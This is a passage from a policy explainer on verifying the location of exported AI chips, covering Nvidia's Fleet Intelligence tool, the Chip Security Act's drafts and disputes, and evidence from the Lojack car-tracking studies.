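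One estimate puts the firmware, the built-in software that would let chips answer, at under $1 million, and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is only about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. The estimate cites Brass and Aarne, but the summary of their 2024 paper puts the total cost of setting up a software-only scheme and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. That total can hardly include a landmark network at $2.5 million or more a year. Neither estimate appears to cover the investigators needed to follow up the results, whose time could easily become the larger expense.

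Proposals differ on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would assign the job to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which already control the firmware. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest. If it reports its own customers, it may lose their future orders and invite questions about its past sales. An independent operator would still need the chip makers' help to install the software and check the signatures.

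CSET wants a single body to keep track of every chip, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If responsibility passed to each new owner instead, a smuggler who bought the chips would be responsible for reporting the smuggling.

The CSET researchers recommend that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. For now, the choice is between pings and inspections. BIS could also use the trial to measure how often honest customers' chips fail the check, which it cannot learn from simulations.

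### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. Customers choose whether to install the software, which sends information to an Nvidia cloud service but cannot change how a chip works. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, Reuters reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia was developing a feature, beginning with Blackwell chips, that estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

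In the same announcement, Nvidia said its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. A timed reply requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, so Nvidia can offer location checks without contradicting its statement.

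Nvidia now calls the software Fleet Intelligence and offers it free to owners of its data-centre chips. According to its technical introduction, a program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them with a key that Nvidia can verify. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run this attestation daily or on demand.

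A pass establishes that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is. The technical introduction describes a dashboard that groups chips by data centre but does not explain how Nvidia would independently confirm their location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system assesses location using data from the server and communication delays. How much regulators should rely on the result depends on details Nvidia has not published, such as where its servers are and how quickly a chip must reply.

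Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but cannot use attestation to verify their identity. This is a limit of Nvidia's current service and need not be permanent, given the H100 prototype.

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use the tool, which had been optional. Cloud providers in South-East Asia first had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, as Megaspeed's was. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check their chips.

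The new requirement could cover many of the buyers that matter most, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips are included, or what happens if an operator refuses. The announcement does not cover universities or ordinary companies that buy chips for their own use, because they are not neoclouds.

Fleet Intelligence currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone bought 136,000. Owners who enrolled voluntarily also probably have the least to hide. Some have a commercial reason to join. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

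Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location "for BIS audits". It has not said whether BIS will receive the data at other times. If BIS sees the data only when it asks for an audit, the tool can help only once BIS already suspects a buyer. Under CSET's proposal, the central organisation would instead report a missing chip to BIS, which would then decide whether to investigate.

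### What a ping misses

A chip cannot respond to a ping while it is packed in a crate, so the method reveals little about its location between export and installation, when a smuggler may divert it. Regulators could set a deadline by which every exported chip must respond from its intended country, but until then they would be relying on shipping papers, physical inspections or perhaps a tracker in the shipment.

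Even after installation, the check works only if the chip responds. A chip may not respond for innocent reasons, such as when its owner is waiting for electricity, has switched off a server for repairs, or keeps sensitive computers off the internet. Regulators would therefore have to decide how to treat chips that don't respond. Treating every one as a violation would burden honest owners, but if regulators ignore them, they will miss many of the chips they most want to find.

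The check's usefulness would depend heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose companies have exported a million chips with location checks, smugglers have diverted 20,000, and none of the diverted chips responds. If 1% of the other 980,000 also fail to respond, for innocent reasons, investigators have 29,800 silent chips, about two-thirds of them diverted. If 5% fail to respond, investigators have 69,000, of which fewer than a third are diverted. Both totals far exceed the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025.

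Investigators could often check silent chips in groups, since there would be eight to a server and often thousands to a buyer. They should also be able to tell breakdowns from diversion. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a buyer with 1,000 chips would expect to replace about one every three months. Hardware faults would therefore be very unlikely to explain 300 chips that had never responded, though an unfinished building might. Investigators could sometimes check for that with a phone call or a satellite photograph before travelling to the site.

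Regulators also need a record of where each chip belongs. A reply from Thailand is reassuring if the owner has permission to use the chip there, but suspicious if the export papers listed India as the destination. Brass and Aarne argued in 2024 that the method would work better with a central registry, and Avellar and Grunewald propose one that lists serial numbers and owners. Ideally the registry would also include later sales between foreign companies, but that requires cooperation from resellers and their governments, which Avellar and Grunewald say may not be feasible everywhere. Where the records are out of date, a legitimate resale will look like smuggling.

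A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A data centre in Malaysia can pass every location check while renting its computing power to a company in China. The rules for remote access determine whether that is allowed, and a location check cannot enforce them.

A failed check gives investigators a lead, but the chip keeps working wherever it is, and US officials have no power to seize it from a Chinese data centre. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the broad aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings so that less happens in future. For that purpose, the record of who bought a missing chip may be more useful than the chip's exact location. If 2,000 chips sold to one buyer fail to appear within three months, BIS can question the buyer and sellers can hold its next order.

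Speed is one of the main advantages of a location check. An alert after a few months could have interrupted the alleged Super Micro scheme long before prosecutors brought charges, if BIS had followed up.

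## What would the Chip Security Act require, and why is it disputed?

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted exported AI chips to China or another "destination of concern". A location ping, an inspection or a trusted company's own inventory could satisfy the requirement. Congress had not passed the bill by 7 December 2026, but its leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Supporters expect the checks to expose smugglers and make it safer to export more chips. Opponents doubt that the technology is ready and fear that foreign customers will stop trusting American hardware.

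### From first draft to defence bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was planning a bill to have regulators track chips after sale and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. Later that month Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. Eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Later drafts keep the tracking but don't block unlicensed chips from starting up.

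The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The full House did not then vote on it as a separate bill. In June its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, proposed adding it to the defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By July lawmakers were also trying to add two other measures, one on chip sales to China and one on chip-making machines. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

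The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November the three chip measures were still only under consideration for the Senate's version. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, approved them on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). He had not signalled support before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

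Both chambers must still pass the same text, and the president must sign it. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act. The negotiators may have changed the wording since June. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the choice of methods in Huizenga's amendment.

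### What the June 2026 text requires

The amendment covers chips and computers that BIS lists under export-control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, and similar products, if companies design or market them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The rules would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. They would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to factories that only make chips to another company's design.

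Commerce could accept any of these checks:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

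An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply by counting its own chips, provided it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The amendment calls this an "attestation", meaning a statement by the company rather than a cryptographic signature from a chip. The conditions about control apply only to US companies and their subsidiaries. For other organisations, the only test in the text is whether Commerce considers them reliable. Such judgements can be wrong or premature, as Nvidia's early certification of Megaspeed suggests.

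Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand pings from a new cloud firm in Singapore but accept an inventory from a long-established one in Japan.

The law would take effect in stages. The dates below assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Time after signing | What Commerce would do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
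| 210 days | Tell Congress which checks it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the checks | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years | Report on possible improvements, then again each year for three years | 31 December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after a review | Require the improvements, if it chooses to | End of 2030, for the first review |

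Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that these periods are far too long and that the May 2025 version had shorter ones. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, adds that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, whereas nuclear inspections can be. Both criticisms of the text are fair, although Commerce could act before the deadlines and require surprise inspections in its rule. If smuggling continued at the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, about 280,000 more chips would reach China in the year before the checks became compulsory.

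### How the wording changed

Comparing the June amendment with an earlier draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), shows how much discretion Commerce has gained.

| Provision | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
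| What triggers a report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | A check that fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
| Who must supply information for a register of chips | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip |
| Improved checks after a later review | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

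The first change narrows the check to whether chips are in a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a reseller moved chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, the 2025 draft would treat them as being in the wrong place, and the licence holder would have to report the move on learning of it. Under the 2026 text, a check could still clear them because they are not in China. The narrower question is easier to answer with a ping. But the smuggling routes investigators have described usually pass through third countries, so an unexplained move to one can be an early warning.

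Commerce could now leave out the reporting duty altogether. If it kept the duty, a company might have to report chips that failed to respond, after a reasonable time for repairs. The 2025 draft required a report only when the company had credible information that something was wrong, and a failure to respond might not have met that standard. Because it may be the main sign that a smuggler has taken a chip, the new trigger could be much more useful to investigators, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

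The main requirement also changed. The committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only so far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. A cautious report from Commerce in the first seven months could therefore lead to a modest rule.

The Act would still let the Commerce Department keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand that information from resellers as well as from Nvidia. These powers are optional, and the Act's effect would depend heavily on whether the department used them. Breaking the rules would carry the same penalties as other export violations.

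### The case for the bill

Brian Mast, a supporter of the bill and chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that because the United States exports these chips in large numbers, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, says the bill would make existing export controls more effective.

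The argument for deterrence is strongest for large, repeated schemes. Missing chips from a first delivery could lead sellers to refuse a second, which would matter more to a buyer who wants new servers every month than to a broker who plans one small deal and may be gone before anybody checks. The checks would also give investigators leads, and Huizenga's amendment lists identifying and monitoring "smuggling intermediaries" as one aim of the later improvements. But BIS would need to make reporting compulsory to get these leads promptly.

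Supporters also argue that checks would allow more trade. According to the August 2025 draft, there would be "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries once the United States could detect smuggling more easily. This argument matters more now that BIS requires licences for Malaysia and Singapore. A law-abiding data centre operator there could offer evidence that its chips had not been moved, and officials could then approve an order they might otherwise refuse.

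More exports could also mean more diversion in total, even if the checks worked. Suppose that without checks, officials would allow 10,000 chips to go to a risky country, and smugglers would divert 20% of them, or 2,000. With checks, officials allow 30,000. If the diverted share falls to 5%, smugglers get 1,500 chips, so diversion falls even though exports triple. If the share falls only to 10%, they get 3,000. Total diversion falls only if the checks reduce the diverted share by a larger factor than exports grow.

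The June text also does not guarantee easier exports. Under that text, Commerce would recommend any changes that would give countries "more flexibility". The August draft mentioned faster licensing for products with improved checks, but the amendment refers only to unspecified incentives. A buyer who accepted tracking in the hope of getting more chips would have no legal right to them.

### Objections about feasibility, cost and security

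Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, denied in May 2025 that smuggling happens, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Nvidia no longer denies it, so the dispute is now about how to stop it.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The evidence against the last of these claims is fairly strong. Independent technical experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available. By December, Nvidia had privately demonstrated its location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software used security functions already built into Nvidia's GPUs.

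Foster's unconfirmed account also suggests this. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The magazine noted that this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

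The objection that the technology is untested is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's tool has mainly worked with customers who chose to install it, whereas a legal requirement would also have to work with reluctant owners, unreliable connections and companies that want to deceive the system. Nvidia would not discuss with Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill partly addresses this objection by letting Commerce choose inspections or inventories instead, and by limiting the first round to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. This flexibility makes the requirement easier to meet, though its benefits become harder to predict.

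The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provided the money. That is about $2 million a year, or less than 1% of BIS's current budget. At the bureau's average spending per position, $2 million would pay for roughly five posts a year, so the estimate allows for few new investigators.

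Companies would also bear costs. The highest published estimate for a landmark network is $12.5 million a year, the price of about 250 chips at $50,000 each. Nvidia could easily afford that. Regular inspections and paperwork would burden a small reseller more, especially if it had to trace chips it had resold. Commerce would have to analyse these costs before proposing its rule, and the industry could comment.

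The security objection is that any new function for communicating with a chip could give hackers or a government a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping software would be transparent, controlled by the owner and carried over channels that customers already use to manage their chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not call for GPS tracking, kill switches or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area.

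The bill's text largely supports them. It tells Commerce not to read the Act as requiring a kill switch, geofencing, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates this when it says the bill "prohibits these vulnerabilities". The bill does not ban kill switches, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The June text also weakened a related safeguard. The earlier August draft ruled out reading the Act to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the June text changed this to "meaningfully undermine".

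Wary customers might worry more about future legislation than about the present bill. According to Newsroom America, Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. That resembles his original plan from May 2025. Although the present bill requires no remote lock, its supporters cannot promise foreign buyers that Congress will never add one.

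A register of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would also be sensitive. The amendment requires Commerce to explain how its regulations could work in countries with data-privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. It requires a study of new vulnerabilities only for the improved checks that might follow. Opponents could reasonably ask for the same study before the first checks begin.

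### Would lawful buyers go elsewhere?

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The measures could, for example, drive away honest customers, because a hospital or cloud company with no intention of smuggling might still prefer a supplier that does not monitor its equipment.

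The clearest sign of distrust comes from China, where authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged tracking features in its chips. No American law yet required such features, so a proposal alone was enough to create suspicion, or at least to give Beijing a reason to express it.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, an advanced chip one generation older than Blackwell. Two months later Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Fear of tracking might have contributed. But American licence conditions and Beijing's efforts to promote Chinese chips could have had the same effect, so the lack of sales does not show how much that fear affected purchases.

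Other purchases suggest that many Chinese customers still want Nvidia's products. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from less advanced chips sold in China. Most of the institutions that bought restricted chips in Kondi's procurement records have ties to the Chinese government, so they are likely to take official warnings seriously. Smuggling is also evidence of demand, since customers pay extra for chips that come without normal support.

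However, the behaviour of Chinese buyers is weak evidence of how lawful buyers elsewhere would behave. China's government can press companies to buy domestic products, and the United States already denies them the best American chips. The customers most affected by the bill would be in places like Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf, where buyers usually have more choice of suppliers and may be more willing to accept checks in return for a licence.

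There is little evidence so far from purchases in those countries. Owners have enrolled more than 100,000 chips in Nvidia's monitoring tool, which suggests that some customers do not mind it. Nvidia's decision to make the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds also suggests that it did not expect to lose most of them as customers. But Nvidia was under heavy political pressure and announced the decision three days before Huang faced the Senate, so it may not have acted willingly. Orders from these neoclouds over the next year should be more informative, particularly if Nvidia enforces the requirement before Commerce does.

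Buyers would also find it hard to avoid the requirement by switching suppliers. A buyer who left Nvidia for AMD, another American designer, would face the same legal requirement on comparable chips. To avoid it, the buyer would need a foreign chip outside US controls with software and performance good enough to justify the switch. The risk to American companies would therefore grow as foreign chips improved.

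The amendment provides for this possibility. Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year, and could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that the checks were inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with the supply of foreign chips. A fall in Nvidia's sales alone would not be enough. Commerce would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with detailed figures.

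## What did hidden trackers do to car theft in the United States?

The United States has not yet required location checks on AI chips, so nobody can measure their effect on smuggling. A close and well-studied parallel is Lojack, a radio transmitter that American car owners began hiding in their cars in 1986. Car theft fell sharply in the cities where Lojack was introduced, even though only about one car in fifty had it after five years. Most of the benefit went to people who had never bought Lojack, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

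### How Lojack works

The dealer hides a transmitter about the size of a deck of cards in one of about twenty places in the car. It has its own battery and stays silent until the owner reports a theft. Police then switch it on remotely, and patrol cars and helicopters follow the signal, even when the car is inside a building or a shipping container. The car has no sticker to warn thieves. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains that the company sells the device to recover stolen cars rather than to deter theft, and that advertising it could prompt thieves to take countermeasures.

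Massachusetts adopted the system first. Buyers paid $595 for a unit and received a 20% insurance discount, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. About 300 police cruisers carried receivers, which cost $1,500 each and could detect a signal five to seven miles away. Up to April 1988, police took an average of 90 minutes to recover a stolen car with a transmitter. By 1990, about 31,000 vehicles in the state had a transmitter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Radio Devices Will Help Police Track Stolen Cars*.

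Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000, and the arrest rate was about three times as high. These figures come from *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

### Comparing cities with and without Lojack

Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986, then expanded to South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990. By December 1994 it was in 12 markets. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used these differences in timing to separate the effect of Lojack from other changes in car theft.

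The study covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides about it. It also included figures on the local economy, the police and the age of the population, any of which could affect theft. Suppose theft falls by 30% in a city after Lojack arrives and by 10% in similar cities without it. A before-and-after count would attribute the whole 30% to Lojack, but comparing the cities shows that only about 20 percentage points of the fall are specific to the city with trackers.

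Cities with Lojack averaged about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 people, compared with 12 across all 57 cities, so Lojack's choice of cities was not random. The economist Steven Landsburg describes the resulting problem in *Property Is Theft*, a magazine column: theft affects the spread of Lojack as well as the other way round, because drivers buy more security equipment and regulators behave differently when theft is high.

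This could bias the result in either direction. If drivers buy trackers because theft is rising, trackers will be associated with more theft and may wrongly appear ineffective. But if regulators approve Lojack when theft is at its peak, theft may fall afterwards for other reasons, and Lojack will appear to have caused the fall. The staggered start gives some protection, since one national peak cannot explain falls that begin in different years. Landsburg reports that the effect was still very large after Ayres and Levitt accounted for both kinds of feedback.

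Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state. They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. NBER also reports that after Lojack arrived, theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are before-and-after changes, so they include the effects of everything else that affected theft in those years.

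A rough calculation suggests how much of such a fall Lojack could explain. An invented city with a million people, 500,000 cars and the average theft rate for a Lojack city would have 18,000 thefts a year. If 2% of its cars had trackers, and every three trackers prevented one theft a year, the 10,000 trackers would prevent about 3,300 thefts, or 19%. That is close to the fall in Los Angeles. To cut theft by half, as in Boston, the city would need trackers in more than 5% of its cars. Boston had trackers for longer than anywhere else, so its coverage may have been unusually high, but other causes probably contributed.

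Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably. This counts against explaining the fall in car theft by a stronger economy or more police, which should have reduced burglary and robbery too. It is weaker evidence that car thieves did not turn to other crimes. Car theft makes up about one in eight property crimes that Americans report to the police, according to *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011). If car theft fell by 20% and thieves replaced every lost theft with another property crime, those other crimes would rise by only about 3%, which researchers could easily miss.

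### Why private buyers buy too few

Lojack does not make its owner's car less likely to be stolen, because thieves cannot see it. Ayres and Levitt therefore treated any fall in theft as a benefit to drivers in general. They estimated that in high-crime areas, one more tracker benefited society by fifteen times its cost, and that the buyer received less than 10% of that benefit. Landsburg puts the figures at about $1,500 a year in prevented losses for a device that costs about $100 a year.

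The invented city shows where such numbers come from. With 18,000 thefts a year among 500,000 cars, each car has a 3.6% chance of being stolen in a year. A tracker reduces the loss from a theft by $3,000, so it saves an uninsured owner about $108 a year on average, barely more than it costs. It also prevents a third of a theft elsewhere, which is worth about $1,330 to other people at $4,000 a theft. The buyer therefore receives 7.5% of the total benefit.

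In a safer city, where the chance of theft is 1%, the same owner would save only $30 and would have no financial reason to buy a tracker. An owner with theft insurance gains even less, because the insurer pays for most of the loss. So most drivers sensibly go without, although each tracker is worth far more to the city than it costs. This is a positive externality. People buy too few trackers for the same reason they buy too many polluting products, which is that they ignore the effects on everyone else.

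Insurers could in theory fix this by paying customers to install trackers, but an insurer with 10% of the market receives only 10% of the savings from fewer thefts, and its competitors get the rest. Landsburg adds that many states prohibited large discounts. Massachusetts instead required insurers to give a discount, which by 2009 was at least 25% for cars with both a recovery system and another anti-theft device. Ayres and Levitt judged that existing discounts were much smaller than the social benefit would justify.

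The fifteen-to-one ratio applies to adding one more tracker when few cars had them, and it would shrink as coverage rose. Cook and MacDonald put the savings in the same study lower, at about $10 in theft costs for each dollar spent. Even if the true figure were half that, trackers would still be a bargain for the city but a poor purchase for most individual drivers.

### How a few trackers can threaten many thieves

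If 3% of a city's cars have hidden trackers, someone who steals one car has a 97% chance of picking a car without one. A professional thief takes the 3% risk with every theft. Many professionals supply chop shops, which dismantle stolen cars and sell the parts. If a shop receives 50 stolen cars, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. The same formula gives the chance that random return requests will include a missing chip.

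| Share of cars with trackers | 1 stolen car | 10 stolen cars | 50 stolen cars | 100 stolen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

One tracked car can expose many other thefts. According to The Auto Channel's *LoJack Records Milestone 100th 'Chop Shop' Bust Assist* (1999), police in Los Angeles that year followed a signal from a stolen Jeep to two people who were removing its top. One of them gave an address that led officers to parts from more than 100 cars. That account is publicity for Lojack, but Ayres and Levitt had already counted 53 chop shops in Los Angeles that police broke up with Lojack's help.

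Gonzalez-Navarro models this as a chop shop's choice of how many cars to handle. Each extra car brings in more money but also raises the chance that police will find the shop, which would then lose its income from all the cars. If each car has a probability P of exposing the shop and every car is equally profitable, the most profitable number is roughly 1/P. For example, if ordinary police work gives each car a 1% chance of exposing the shop, the owner does best with about 100 cars. Trackers in 3% of cars raise that chance to about 4%, which lowers the best number to about 25. So trackers can reduce theft even if every shop stays in business.

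The 78% figure assumes, among other things, that each car the shop receives has a 3% chance of having a tracker, independent of the others. That was only roughly true, because dealers installed Lojack in new cars. If a third of cars are new and only those have trackers, a 3% overall rate means that 9% of new cars have one, and a shop that deals only in old cars would never receive a tracked car.

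Thieves must also be unable to tell which cars have trackers, and police must act on the signal. If police followed up only half the time, the chance of exposure for a shop with 50 cars would fall from 78% to 53%.

Some of the fall in theft may have come from arrests rather than deterrence, because a thief in jail can't steal cars, even if no other thief ever hears of Lojack. In the invented city, thieves would take about 360 tracked cars a year. If one in five of those thefts led police to someone who stole 50 cars a year, the arrests alone would prevent 3,600 thefts, slightly more than the 3,300 that Ayres and Levitt's estimate implies. This optimistically assumes that nobody would replace the jailed thieves. But it shows that a third of a theft prevented per tracker is plausible, and that arrests may have contributed as much as the fear of arrest.

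### Other explanations for the fall in theft

American car theft peaked in 1991 and then fell for three decades. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) attributes the fall to the electronic engine immobiliser, which prevents a car from starting without the right key. General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986, the same year that Lojack started. The annual theft rate for new cars of these models fell from 9.5 per 1,000 in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. The rate for similar models without immobilisers fell only from 4.5 to 4.3.

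This is strong evidence that immobilisers worked, and Lojack was in too few places to explain a national fall of about 80%. But manufacturers sold cars with immobilisers all over the country, so immobilisers should have reduced theft in cities without Lojack too. They do not easily explain why theft fell more in the cities that had it. Lojack could explain that difference even if immobilisers explain the national fall.

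Immobilisers could still have made Lojack's effect look larger than it was. If thieves in high-theft cities particularly liked the General Motors models, those cities, where Lojack tended to operate, would have gained most from immobilisers. The error was probably modest in the early years because only new cars had immobilisers, and replacing the country's cars takes at least ten years. Boston's early experience is useful evidence because Lojack had been operating there for five years before theft peaked nationally. Los Angeles adopted it only in July 1990, so much of the later fall in theft there coincided with the national one.

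Insurance fraud also complicates the results. Ayres (2007), in *freakonomics of car theft*, describes riding with police in New Haven as they tracked a stolen car to the house of the owner's cousin. The owner had arranged the theft to collect the insurance and did not know that the car, bought used, contained a Lojack. Ayres now suspects that trackers deter many such schemes. If so, some of the thefts they prevented would have been staged, and Lojack may make its owner's car less likely to be reported stolen, contrary to the 1998 study's assumption.

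Fewer fraudulent theft reports could explain little of the decline if only owners who knew they had a tracker stopped filing them. If 2% of cars had trackers and were reported stolen at the usual rate, eliminating every report from their owners would reduce the total by only 2%. The effect could be larger if used-car owners in general worried about hidden trackers. Fewer false claims would still save insurers money, but would not show whether trackers deter professional thieves.

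Later researchers have built on the American estimate more than they have retested it. Cook and MacDonald call Lojack the only anti-theft device with a thorough cost-benefit analysis and consider the evidence for it much stronger than that for better locks. They wrote before Farrell's study of immobilisers, however. Gonzalez-Navarro also starts from the American result. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but the estimate of its size relies heavily on one team's analysis of a period when car theft was changing quickly.

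### Did thieves move to other places or older cars?

Theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less than in the central cities. It should have risen if thieves had simply moved to the suburbs. Some may still have moved, and theft there might have fallen further if they hadn't. Drivers outside the cities could also have bought trackers, so the fall is not clear proof that trackers in the cities reduced theft in places without them. Any displacement within the state was still smaller than the total reduction in theft.

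Thieves could also have crossed into another state. According to Landsburg, Ayres and Levitt looked at whether thieves were moving to other cities or taking up burglary, and concluded that Lojack mostly prevented crime instead of shifting it. Hiding the trackers makes this more likely, because a thief who stays in the city can't easily tell which cars are safe to steal. But thieves can still tell which cities have Lojack, and could avoid the risk by moving to one without it.

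Thieves could also avoid trackers by stealing older cars. They do make this kind of switch when they can recognise the protected cars. Cook and MacDonald report that after US regulators made manufacturers stamp identification numbers on the parts of some new models, theft shifted markedly towards older cars without the stamps. Lojack may have caused a similar shift, but this cannot have cancelled out the benefit. City theft figures count cars of every age, so a complete switch from new cars to old ones would have left the total unchanged.

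In Mexico, Ford advertised which of its models carried Lojack, so thieves had much more information than in the United States. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that some thefts there did move to states without the system.

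## What changed in Mexico when thieves knew which cars were tracked?

Thefts of certain new Ford models fell by 48% in four Mexican states after Ford began selling them there with Lojack. In the states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%. Thieves had taken far fewer of these cars in those states before, so the extra thefts offset only about 18% of the reduction, according to Gonzalez-Navarro.

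The 18% estimate is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the same study estimated displacement at around 100%, mainly because it also found a rise in thefts of other models.

### Ford's programme

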